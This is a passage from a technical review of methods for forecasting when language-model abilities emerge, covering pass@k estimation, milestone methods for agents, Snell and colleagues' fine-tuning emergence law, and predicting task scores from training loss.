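In a later paper, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from each sample by pooling information across questions. They assume that the pass rates on a benchmark follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, and choose the parameters that make the observed successes and failures most probable. A question with no successes is still evidence of how much of the benchmark is very hard. They also give more samples to the hardest questions, because distinguishing a 25% pass rate from a 75% one hardly affects the estimate.

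They aim to predict pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single question with success probability p per attempt, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Using 10,000 samples across a whole benchmark, the method came closer than earlier ones to the results of drawing 10,000 samples for every question. But the forecast depends on the shape of the beta curve near zero, where there is the least data to check it. It also covers only more attempts by the same model, so a forecaster would have to combine it with a law for model size to predict what a larger model can do.

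Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing from an altered distribution in which the rare output is more common, then giving each success less weight to compensate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applied this to StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and for most requests got about the same estimate from 1,000 samples as from 10,000 ordinary ones. The method requires a suitable altered distribution, which may be harder to find for correct proofs than for harmful answers.

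How far pass rates can be extrapolated is the subject of *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025). They used the Pythia family, with eight sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and eight checkpoints of each, and sampled answers to 128 problems from GSM8K (school arithmetic in words) and 128 from MATH (competition mathematics). Their law has the same form as the task law, with compute C in place of parameters and an added floor:

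−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀/C^α

The backtest's target was the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model, which used 2.2 × 10²² FLOP of compute. On GSM8K, the forecasts for one attempt and for 100 attempts became reliable once the fit included checkpoints within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the factor was about 30. These forecasts extrapolate much further than the factor of 2.5 in Hu and colleagues' work, but their errors are larger. For one and 100 attempts, the errors levelled off at around 10% of −log(pass@k). If the true pass rate is 2%, a 10% error in its logarithm could make the forecast as low as 1.4% or as high as 3.0%.

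The fitted floor E₀ shows why extrapolating further is risky. For a single attempt at GSM8K it was about 2, which means that no amount of compute would lift the pass rate above 14%. A second law, with separate terms for parameters and training tokens, fitted the same results more closely and put the floor at 3.87, which means a ceiling of 2%. The two laws forecast the target about equally well, so a good backtest is little evidence of where the curve levels off. For the same reason, it isn't safe to assume, as Hu and colleagues do, that the floor is zero.

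Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted a law that predicts pass rates from the probability the model gives to the benchmark's reference solution. On GSM8K, the law's parameters hardly changed even when they fitted it to models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target, which is surprising given how many other correct solutions there are. On MATH, the parameters held steady only down to models with about 100 times less compute. The forecasts were no more accurate than those made from compute. The law also takes the target's probability for the reference solution as its input, so a forecaster would have to predict that probability too if the target did not exist yet.

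### Milestones and expert help for agents

Agents are models connected to software that lets them run commands and work through long tasks. A single attempt can take an agent hours, so sampling 100,000 attempts is impractical. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed two ways to estimate a small success rate from few attempts. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both.

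The milestone method cuts a task into stages and starts the agent at the beginning of each stage, as if it had already completed the earlier ones. The estimated success rate is the product of the rates for the stages:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Suppose a task has three stages, each with a success rate of 10%, so that the whole task succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. A hundred attempts at the whole task will probably all fail, but a hundred attempts at each stage will produce about ten successes per stage. Multiplying the three measured rates will then typically give an estimate within about 50% of the true value. Højmark and colleagues prove that, if the task consists of these stages in this order, splitting it never makes the estimate noisier, provided each stage is sampled as many times as the whole task would have been.

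They tested the method on ten tasks with two to eight milestones, such as debugging a program and using its output in a calculation. They ran GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 times on each whole task and 100 times on each stage. When they counted an attempt as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval on just one task. When they counted any correct final answer, as most people would, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method's estimates were generally too low. On a scavenger hunt through a series of folders, the estimated success rate was 39% and the actual rate was 79%.

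The underestimate occurs because agents find routes the evaluator didn't plan for, such as skipping a milestone, reaching milestones in a different order, or guessing. This could be worse for forecasting than a constant error. If more capable models find more of these routes, the underestimate will grow with model size, and a curve fitted to milestone estimates will be too shallow. Højmark and colleagues didn't test this, since they ran each task on only one model.

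The relative error was largest for the rarest success in their set. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed a script-editing task in 3% of attempts, but the milestone estimate was 0.1%. Part of the error came from starting the second stage with the agent's own poor solutions to the first. When they started it from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%.

Expert best-of-N is for tasks where the agent can't get past a milestone. At each step the model proposes N continuations, a program sorts them by the probability the model gave them, and a human expert goes down the list and picks the first that seems to make progress. If the expert picks number i, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Picking the first option therefore divides the estimate by 2, the second by 6 and the third by 12.

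The method halves the estimated success rate at every step, even for a perfect model. Højmark and colleagues included a trivial task in which the agent submits the number 1 and then keeps doubling it. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%, which is what the method gives for eight first choices in a row. The estimates were too low on all ten tasks and bore little relation to the true rates. Rescaling can't fix this, because adding trivial steps to an easy task can make it need as much expert help as a hard one without changing how often the agent succeeds.

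Often an agent fails every attempt at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what such a record proves about an agent that gets many tries. The answer depends heavily on whether the agent loses its progress when it fails. Suppose each of k milestones has a small success rate p, and the agent makes B milestone attempts in total. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of finishing is about Bp^k. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about (Bp)^k/k!, which grows far faster with B.

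For four milestones with ten failures at each, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that the evaluator can be 97.5% confident that the completion risk stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent never does better in use than it did from the evaluator's prepared starting points, and that it has no route around the milestones. The agents that Højmark and colleagues tested found such routes.

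## Fine-tuning small models to locate the emergence point

Fine-tuning can detect early progress on multiple-choice tests, where repeated sampling fails. When Snell and colleagues fine-tuned weak models on a task, scores began to rise at a higher pretraining loss than few-shot scores did. A higher loss means a weaker model, so fine-tuning moved the emergence point to models that otherwise score at chance, and using more examples moved it to still weaker models.

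This suggests a way to forecast emergence. A researcher can find the emergence point after fine-tuning on thousands of examples, then on hundreds, and extend the trend down to the handful in a few-shot prompt.

### Evidence for the shift

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of the OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. The fine-tuned scores followed the same kind of bent line as the few-shot scores, but the bend came at a higher loss. Models of different sizes but equal loss also had similar scores after fine-tuning. Checkpoints from a single training run can therefore replace a series of separately trained models, which saves a lot of money.

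*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) provides independent evidence for the shift from a much wider set of models. The researchers fine-tuned 56 public models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Older models often started at chance and gained ten percentage points or more. For MMLU, the researchers trained the models on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, so the shift doesn't require training on questions from MMLU itself.

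They also fitted a bent line to the scores against the logarithm of compute. The fit accounted for 94% of the variation in MMLU scores before fine-tuning and 99% after. For GSM8K, it accounted for 90% before and 96% after. Because each fit covers all 56 models together, these results are evidence for the shift but not for the forecasting formula that Snell and colleagues built on it.

### The emergence law

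The formula has two parts, a bent line for the score and a curve for the position of its elbow:

Perf = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Here D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and C is a constant rather than compute. The other symbols are:

- L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss.
- E(D) is the loss at the elbow after fine-tuning on D examples. As long as L is above it, the max term is zero.
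- B is the floor, the score before the rise starts.
- A is the slope, the number of points gained for each nat below the elbow. The law assumes the same slope for every D.
- k and α set how quickly the elbow moves as D grows. At D = 1 the logarithm is zero, so the elbow is at C.

To use the law, a forecaster goes through these steps:

1. Choose checkpoints from one training run that score at or near chance with a few-shot prompt. Snell and colleagues used between six and nine per task.
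2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on the full training set and on random subsets of it (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on), down to the smallest subset that still lifts some checkpoint above chance. This was often a few hundred examples. Draw every subset twice, since a small sample can be unrepresentative.
3. Fit A, B, k, α and C together by minimising the squared error in the scores, weighting each result in inverse proportion to D.
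4. Set D to the number of examples in the few-shot prompt. E(D) is then the predicted emergence point.

A result from 200 examples counts 16 times as much as one from 3,200, because the forecast concerns the low-data end of the curve. The compute required depends mainly on the number of runs. The published checkpoints and subsets require 78 fine-tuning runs for MMLU and 189 for CoLA, a test of whether English sentences are grammatical, not counting the search for good training settings.

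Fine-tuning also slightly raises the floor, probably because models learn trivial features of the data. For example, always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6% on GSM8K. An optional parameter, Δ, accounts for this rise so that the fit can also include the few-shot scores, but it improved the predictions only slightly.

Step 4 treats five examples in a prompt as equivalent to fine-tuning on five examples. This assumption is hard to justify in theory, but it matters less in practice because the logarithm changes slowly. Snell and colleagues tried other values of D and found little effect on accuracy as long as D stayed below about ten times the number of examples in the prompt.

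To estimate uncertainty, they drew 100,000 sets of parameters by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples parameter values more often the better they fit the data. Each set gives an elbow, and the interval covers the middle 90% of those elbows. The sampler was unstable until they rescaled the fitting error by a factor they called the temperature. They picked the largest factor that still centred the samples on the best fit, so the width of the interval partly depends on that choice.

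### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A developer has four checkpoints with losses of 2.5, 2.4, 2.3 and 2.2, which all score about 25% on a four-option test with five examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning, they score as follows:

| Fine-tuning examples | Loss 2.5 | Loss 2.4 | Loss 2.3 | Loss 2.2 | Fitted elbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 36% | 51% | 66% | 81% | 2.57 |
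| 800 | 25% | 26% | 41% | 56% | 2.41 |
| 200 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 36% | 2.27 |

With 3,200 examples, performance rises 15 points for each 0.1 nats that loss falls, so the slope A is 150 points per nat. With 200 examples, only one checkpoint is above chance, which isn't enough to determine both a slope and an elbow, but it is enough to locate the elbow because the slope is shared. That checkpoint is 11 points above the floor at a loss of 2.2, so the elbow is about 11/150 = 0.07 nats higher, at a loss of about 2.27.

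The three elbows fit k = 0.008, α = 2 and C = 2.05, using natural logarithms. Five examples in the prompt then give

E(5) = 2.05 + 0.008 × (1.61)² ≈ 2.07

This is the elbow of the seven-model family invented earlier, and on that family's scaling law it corresponds to about 2.8 billion parameters. (The numbers were chosen to agree.)

The extrapolation is sensitive to small changes in the scores, however. If the lone score of 36% were three points higher, the elbow for 200 examples would move up by 0.02 nats and the forecast would rise to 2.18, which corresponds to a model with 1.7 billion parameters. If the score were three points lower, the forecast would drop to 1.92, which corresponds to 7 billion parameters. Real fits use more subsets and checkpoints, which reduces such errors, but the smallest subsets still strongly influence the result.

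### Predicting the larger OpenLLaMA models

Snell and colleagues backtested the law on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, fitting it only to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model. They defined the true emergence point as the elbow of a bent line fitted to the few-shot scores of all the checkpoints, including those of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

| Task | Predicted elbow (nats) | True elbow (nats) | Error | 90% interval for the prediction |
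|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 1.825 to 1.869 |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 1.813 to 2.003 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 1.712 to 1.804 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.781 to 1.843 |

All four predictions fall within the 0.1 nats of error that Snell and colleagues allowed. But two of the four intervals, those for MMLU and CoLA, don't contain the true elbow, which should happen only about one time in twenty if the intervals had 90% coverage and the tasks were independent. Intervals produced instead by refitting the law to 1,000 resampled versions of the data missed on the same two tasks.

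To find out how early the law works, they removed the most-trained checkpoints one at a time.

| Task | Longest successful lead | Training tokens of the best checkpoint in that fit | Error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 | 629 billion | 0.076 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 | 210 billion | 0.044 |
| CoLA | 2.3 | 839 billion | 0.026 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 | 1 trillion | 0.003 |

The lead of 3.9 on GSM8K depends on disregarding one failed prediction. With the last three checkpoints removed, the prediction missed by 0.110 nats, just over the limit. With four removed, it was within the limit again, which gives the 3.9. Snell and colleagues attribute the failure to noise, which is plausible, but a forecaster who stopped at the first failure would need the checkpoint trained on 629 billion tokens. That takes three times the compute of the four-removed case and cuts the lead to about 1.3.

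On GSM8K, three of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored under 3% but were already past the elbow that the researchers fitted to all the models. Nobody would have noticed this without the larger models. Removing those checkpoints gives a cleaner test. They are probably the last three, in which case that test is the one that narrowly failed.

The law's predictions are also sensitive to which checkpoints and subsets are used to fit it. Snell and colleagues refitted it 72 times, 18 times per task, leaving out some of the checkpoints or subsets each time. The prediction missed by more than 0.1 nats in 26 refits, including ten on CommonsenseQA but only two on GSM8K. Some refits were deliberately severe, such as dropping the three smallest subsets, which led to misses of 1.0 nats on CommonsenseQA and 1.5 on CoLA. But a milder change, using one random draw of each subset instead of two, could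 also produce a large error. On CommonsenseQA, the error was 0.035 nats with one draw and 1.557 with the other.

They also compared the law with a version that uses D instead of its logarithm, and the logarithmic version generally did better. They made this comparison on the same four tasks, so the backtest may overstate the accuracy of the version they kept.

### What 0.1 nats means in compute

A tolerance of 0.1 nats sounds strict, but its meaning depends on how quickly loss falls with compute. Snell and colleagues fitted a scaling law to four Llama 2 models, all trained on 2 trillion tokens:

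L = 1.594 × N^(−0.089) + 0.408

where N is in billions of parameters. With the number of tokens fixed, compute is proportional to N. On this law, lowering the loss from 1.83 to 1.73 takes 2.3 times the compute, and lowering it from 1.93 to 1.83 takes 2.1 times. A prediction for an elbow at 1.83 therefore counts as correct anywhere in a range that spans almost a factor of five. The OpenLLaMA models learned from different text, so these factors are only approximate for them.

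The leads are of similar size. By the same law, a lead of 1.9 corresponds to a loss difference of 0.08 nats, and a lead of 2.3 to 0.11 nats. Always predicting that emergence would start at the best available checkpoint would probably have passed the test on CommonsenseQA without any fine-tuning, and would have come close on CoLA. The actual CommonsenseQA prediction was far more accurate, with an error of 0.003 nats, but the pass mark does not distinguish it from this crude rule.

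On MMLU and GSM8K the leads correspond to about 0.20 nats, so the crude rule would have failed and the law added information. MMLU is the clearer case because the prediction on GSM8K failed. Even on MMLU, the error at the longest lead was 0.076 nats, which corresponds to almost a factor of two in compute.

A developer who knows that an ability will probably appear within the next fourfold increase in compute could still use that to decide which model to train next. But this is much less warning than the thousandfold lead in compute that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

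### Ranking datasets, and a forecast for Llama 2

A developer choosing between two pretraining datasets would like to know which will produce an ability sooner, without training a large model on each. Snell and colleagues tried to predict this for OpenLLaMA V1 and V2, which were trained on different text. They measured the loss of both on the same held-out web text, C4, and fitted the law to each version's 3-billion-parameter checkpoints. On MMLU, the law predicted an elbow at a loss of 2.311 for V2 and 2.254 for V1. The true values were 2.318 and 2.226, so the law correctly predicted that the ability would emerge at a higher loss in V2.

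This was a single pair, so a random guess would have had a 50% chance of getting the order right. The two versions also split text into tokens differently, which alone can change the loss per token. Developers ultimately care about compute, and V2's earlier emergence saves compute only if V2's loss on C4 falls about as fast as V1's during training.

In the other application, Snell and colleagues forecast when models would begin to solve APPS, a benchmark of programming problems that was too hard for every Llama 2 model. With two solved examples in the prompt, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models solved 0.04% of the problems and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. The researchers fine-tuned all three models on subsets of the APPS training problems. The scores rose and the elbow moved with the amount of data, as on the easier tasks. The law predicted a few-shot elbow at a loss of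 1.361, below the roughly 1.5 that the largest model had reached.

The Llama 2 scaling law implies that a model needs about 325 billion parameters to reach that loss, with a 90% interval from roughly 250 to 500 billion. The resampling method gave a wider interval, from 225 to 830 billion. The 325-billion estimate is 4.6 times the size of the 70-billion-parameter model, a slightly longer lead than any in the backtest, and nobody has tested the forecast.

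Both intervals include uncertainty about the elbow but not about the scaling law. The researchers read the law's four data points off a published graph. A curve with a floor of 1.0 nats instead of 0.408 passes within 0.01 nats of all four points. With that curve, the same predicted elbow would fall at about 445 billion parameters instead of 325 billion.

### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or create it?

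A weak model that improves after fine-tuning may already have had the ability without using it, or it may have learned something new. In the first case, the number of examples needed is useful for forecasting because it roughly measures how close the model is to showing the ability without fine-tuning. In the second, the elbow may depend more on the fine-tuning data than on what further pretraining would add.

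Snell and colleagues tested which changes move the elbow on MMLU. Increasing the number of examples in the prompt from zero to five did not move it. Prefix tuning, which trains a few vectors placed before the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, raised the scores of models past the elbow but did not move the elbow either. LoRA, which adds to a weight matrix a small correction built from two thin matrices, did move it. At rank 1, the smallest setting, the correction to a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix has only 6,000 adjustable numbers instead of nine million, yet it moved the elbow about as far as full fine-tuning did.

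So the parameters apparently have to change, but a very restricted change is enough, which makes it less likely that the model learned the whole task from scratch. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports experiments on Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, that updated only a fraction of the LoRA parameters. Updating 5% brought out expressions of distress, a known hidden behaviour of the model, about as strongly as updating all of them. Teaching Gemma to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in almost every sentence, took at least 25%. This suggests that the rank-1 fine-tuning revealed an existing ability rather than teaching a new one. But the comparison with exam questions is loose, because these behaviours are habits of expression rather than skills.

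Interpretability research also supports this view. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning mostly strengthens circuits a model already has. In the Pythia experiments described earlier, an early checkpoint gained most of an ability when researchers gave it a later checkpoint's attention patterns. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* calls learning these patterns a bottleneck. Fine-tuning may supply a small missing piece of this kind that makes the rest usable, in which case it would partly reveal the ability and partly create it. Nobody has shown this for the OpenLLaMA checkpoints.

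Part of what models lack on multiple-choice tests seems to be skill with the answer format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models trained before and after November 2023 on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. When the test compared the probabilities of the answer texts, newer and older models did about equally well for their training compute. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with a list of options to choose from, as in MMLU, the newer models did much better. The older models apparently had much of the knowledge but were worse at the format.

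This creates a problem for forecasts across generations of models. At equal compute, the newer models were ahead by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, but after all the models had the same fine-tuning, the gap was about half a point on both. The newer models were probably ahead because developers had begun to include more task-like material in pretraining. Under the emergence law, such a model has in effect already had some fine-tuning before anyone prompts it, so a forecast based on an older training recipe would put its emergence point too late.

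Snell and colleagues leave open why the elbow moves. They ask whether fine-tuning speeds up a change that pretraining would bring anyway or brings out an ability that is already there. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions to separate teaching from elicitation, which could make the question easier to test.

### Where the law might fail

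The backtest compares one fitted elbow with another. Few-shot scores may not bend sharply, and if they rise gradually, the "true" emergence point depends partly on the slope fitted to the larger models' scores. Even a correct prediction may not show when a model becomes useful. The GSM8K checkpoints were past the elbow but scored barely more than a model that always gives the most common answer.

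The method needs training examples. MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on its test questions and measured scores on its separate validation questions. This doesn't leak answers, but the forecast still relied on a large supply of questions from the same exam. A few hundred good examples may be hard to find for a new or dangerous ability, and researchers may not want to create a training set for a dangerous one.

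False alarms worry me more than any of this would suggest at first sight, because the backtest couldn't have caught one.

Larger models had already improved on all four tasks, so the law was never tested on a task where performance stays at chance. It always predicts an elbow, and it can imply that an ability will never emerge only by placing that elbow below the irreducible loss. Howe ran into the same problem with a precursor inside small networks that normally appears shortly before an ability. The precursor alone gave a false alarm in all 10 runs set up so that the ability could not develop. Adding evidence about the mechanism removed the false alarms, but this can't be done for fine-tuning while its mechanism is unknown.

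Tasks that combine many skills may not respond to fine-tuning in the same way. Snell and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on a broad mixture of tasks with limited data often does little for a model's general ability. They name agents as a case where this could matter. A few hundred examples may teach a model to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter or write out a calculation, but an agent has to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes within one task. However, fine-tuning did move the elbow on APPS, the hardest task they tried. They also tested only transformers, the standard architecture, with ordinary pretraining. Models that have a different architecture or were trained to imitate a larger model might have different abilities at the same loss.

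Later work has cited the law more than tested it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), for example, lists it among related methods. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues support the underlying shift, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a replication of the emergence law or extended it to predict further ahead.

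## Predicting task scores through training loss

Fine-tuning is worth doing when every available model scores at chance. If the small models already beat chance, a developer can more simply forecast the large model's loss from a scaling law, then convert that loss into a score using the relation between loss and score in the small models. This two-stage method has become the usual way to forecast benchmark results, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used it for its flagship model. It is less clear how useful the method is for a task on which the small models haven't begun to improve.

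### Chaining a loss curve and a score curve

The loss curve gives the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + L₀

The score curve is usually S-shaped:

score = b − a / (1 + exp(−k(L − m)))

Here b is the score of a perfect model, b − a is the chance level, m is the loss halfway up the rise, and k sets the steepness of the rise. The developer fits both curves to small models, uses the loss curve to predict the loss at the planned N and D, and then puts that loss into the score curve.

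Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, published the curves they fitted to small models from OLMo, a public model family. For MMLU these are

L = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45

score = 1.00 − 0.74 / (1 + exp(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

The task loss, L, is the model's loss on the text of the right answers, measured in bits per byte. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, the parameter term is 0.21 and the data term is 0.09, so L is about 0.75. The score curve converts that loss into a predicted task score of 52%.

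The real model scored about 49%, and the researchers' own forecast was within 0.6 points of that. Most of the difference probably comes from rounding in the printed coefficients. Changing the exponent from 0.23 to 0.225 lowers the forecast by 2 points.

The effect of an error in the loss forecast depends on where the model is on the score curve. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a short description. Its curve (k = 12.74, midpoint at a loss of 0.77) is much steeper than MMLU's. The table shows how a loss forecast that is 5% too high affects the predicted score on the HellaSwag curve.

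| True loss | True score | Forecast loss | Forecast score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 26.3% | 1.26 | 26.1% | 0.2 points |
| 0.77 | 62.5% | 0.81 | 53.7% | 8.8 points |
| 0.60 | 91.5% | 0.63 | 88.5% | 3.0 points |

At the midpoint the slope is ak/4, which on HellaSwag means 2.3 points of score for every 0.01 of loss, so a forecast is least reliable in the middle of the rise. The tiny error in the top row is weak evidence for the method, since almost any loss forecast would give a score near chance there.

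Bhagia and colleagues found this amplification when they tried a different loss, one that compares the right option with the wrong ones. In principle this is an improvement, because accuracy depends on the wrong options too, and the score curve by itself did become a little more accurate. But the new loss varied over a very narrow range. On PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical knowledge, a model that guesses has a loss of 0.69 and a model with 83% accuracy has a loss of 0.65. A 0.6% error in the forecast loss of the 13-billion-parameter model became a 2.9% error in its score, and on ARC Challenge a 4.7% error became 19.5%. Averaged over eight tasks, the final error for the 7-billion-parameter model was 8.4% with the new loss and 5.2% with the plain task loss.

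### Forecasting an average over many tasks

Errors on single tasks partly cancel when the forecast is for an average. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. Their score curve gives the average error rate over 17 tasks from the loss on held-out web text:

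Err = ε − k × exp(−γL)

If ε and k are 1 and γ is n, the number of tokens in an answer, this becomes 1 − pⁿ, the error rate under exact match. Gadre and colleagues leave all three constants free because a mixture of tasks has no single answer length.

The loss curve was fitted to five small runs, and the error formula to those five plus a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The target model had 6.9 billion parameters and took about 24 times as much compute to train as the largest model used for fitting. The forecast of its average error rate was off, in relative terms, by 0.05% on one text collection, RedPajama, and by 0.14% and 2.94% on the other two.

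Forecasts for individual tasks were much less accurate. For the same RedPajama model, the predicted error rate was off by 5% on ARC-Easy, 14% on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and 26% on HellaSwag. On the other two collections, the HellaSwag prediction was off by about 80%.

The low error on the RedPajama average also depended heavily on the 1.4-billion-parameter run. Without that run, the error rises from 0.05% to 10.64%, and the lead grows from about 24 to about 280.

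Gadre and colleagues' choice of tasks is a more basic problem for predicting emergence. From a pool of 46, they kept only the 17 on which some model with 154 million parameters already beat chance by at least 10 points. This is a sensible way to avoid fitting noise, but it removes every task that had yet to emerge. The average score can also be forecast well even when one task's score jumps unexpectedly, because each task makes up only a seventeenth of the average.

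### A ladder of small models

Bhagia and colleagues forecast scores on individual tasks, which is closer to what someone watching for a particular ability needs. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and training each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Together these took less than 1% of the compute of the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters and were trained on the same mixture of text.

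The researchers used the 16 finished models for the loss curve. They could use about 1,400 points for the score curve, since every checkpoint has both a loss and a score. They also added an invented point to the score curve, with a loss of zero and a score of 100%, because the small models were too weak on some tasks to show where the curve ends.

| Task | Error at 7 billion (points) | Error at 13 billion (points) |
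|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The largest run in the ladder used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the leads were roughly 80-fold and 200-fold. Errors were larger for a 32-billion-parameter model, where the lead was nearly 600-fold. These forecasts still reach much further than those of the emergence law, whose leads were fourfold.

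The predictions for the two ARC tasks were wrong mainly because of the loss curve, which overestimated the target's loss on ARC-Easy by 13% to 16%. Using loss on general web text instead worked far better on these tasks and cut the ARC Challenge error for the smaller target from 10.4 points to 0.9. It did worse on MMLU and HellaSwag, though, and a developer can't know which loss to use for a task until the target exists. Fluctuation in the largest ladder model's loss across its last ten checkpoints gives some warning, because the score curve tended to be less accurate on tasks where that loss fluctuated more, with a correlation of 0.82 over ten tasks. Cutting the ladder's compute to 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's raised the relative error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%.

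All these scores come from a format that suits small models. The evaluator measures the model's loss on the full text of each option and takes the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. MMLU accuracy rises gradually from the smallest models upward in this format, but the ladder models score at about chance in the usual exam format, where the model sees the options and replies with a letter.

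When the answer options were lettered, the two target models' accuracy stayed at chance early in training, then rose quickly, then slowly. On every task, the quick rise came at about 70,000 training steps in the smaller model and 20,000 in the larger one. Based on the batch sizes, each model had used 1.2 to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP by then. No model in the ladder used more than about a sixth of that compute.

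Bhagia and colleagues didn't try to predict this rise from the ladder, because they couldn't fit the score curve to the small models. They fitted it instead to checkpoints of the target models, taken long after the rise, and forecast the final MMLU score to within 0.4 points. By that time the 7-billion-parameter model was about halfway through its training and the 13-billion-parameter model a quarter of the way.

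### Tasks that wait for a loss threshold

The best evidence for using loss as the intermediate step in predicting scores is Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss score about equally. The finding rests mainly on three training runs, with models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The researchers tested a checkpoint every 43 billion tokens on 12 English and Chinese tasks. The three models' scores followed about the same curve when plotted against loss, but on most tasks they did not when plotted against compute. A further 28 models, from 300 million to 6 billion parameters, mostly showed the same relation between loss and score.

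Eight of the 12 tasks improved from the start. The other four (MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K) stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. This shared threshold is surprising because the four tasks differ in language, subject and form of answer.

The evidence for the threshold is weaker than one might expect from the number of models. The 28 smaller models all stayed near chance on these four tasks, so only the three long runs show what happens below a loss of 2.2. Du and colleagues confirmed the link between loss and score on two public families, LLaMA and Pythia, but only on easier tasks. The largest Pythia model scores at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers didn't publish the necessary checkpoints.

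Du and colleagues think scores on the four tasks improve late because the tasks are hard, since RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice prompt, improved from the beginning. The OLMo results suggest that the answer format is part of the explanation, because the same MMLU questions improve early in one format and late in the other. Neither explanation seems complete. GSM8K has no lettered options, so the format can't explain its delay. In OLMo, the two target models also followed different curves from task loss to lettered accuracy, so equal loss doesn't guarantee an equal score for every kind of loss and every format.

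Du and colleagues tried two continuous metrics. One of them, the Brier score, fell while the loss was still above the threshold, but they argue that this doesn't show early progress. A model that always answers A with complete confidence has a Brier score of 1.5 on a test whose right answers are spread evenly over four letters. A model that gives each letter 25% scores 0.75. Both ignore the content of the questions, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that the model has stopped being overconfident. Du and colleagues suspect that something similar explains the smooth Brier curves for four tasks in the "mirage" paper. If that paper divided its Brier scores by the number of options, as they suppose, only the largest model beat guessing on those tasks.

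### Why a threshold can't be extrapolated from above

Du and colleagues write the score above chance as f(L) when the training loss L is below a threshold η, and as zero otherwise. Once a model has crossed η, researchers can find the threshold from its checkpoints. They can then use the loss curve to find every combination of parameters and tokens that would reach that loss.

This can save a lot of compute. The run with 1.5 billion parameters used about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP and the one with 32 billion used about 4.8 × 10²³, but both began to score above chance at about the same loss. If a small model trained for a long time crosses that threshold, a developer could use it to forecast when a model 20 times the size will cross it too.

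Until it does, any lower η fits the flat scores equally well. The S-shaped curve seems to offer a way out because it is never perfectly flat. Far above the midpoint, however, it reduces to

score − chance ≈ a × exp(km) × exp(−kL)

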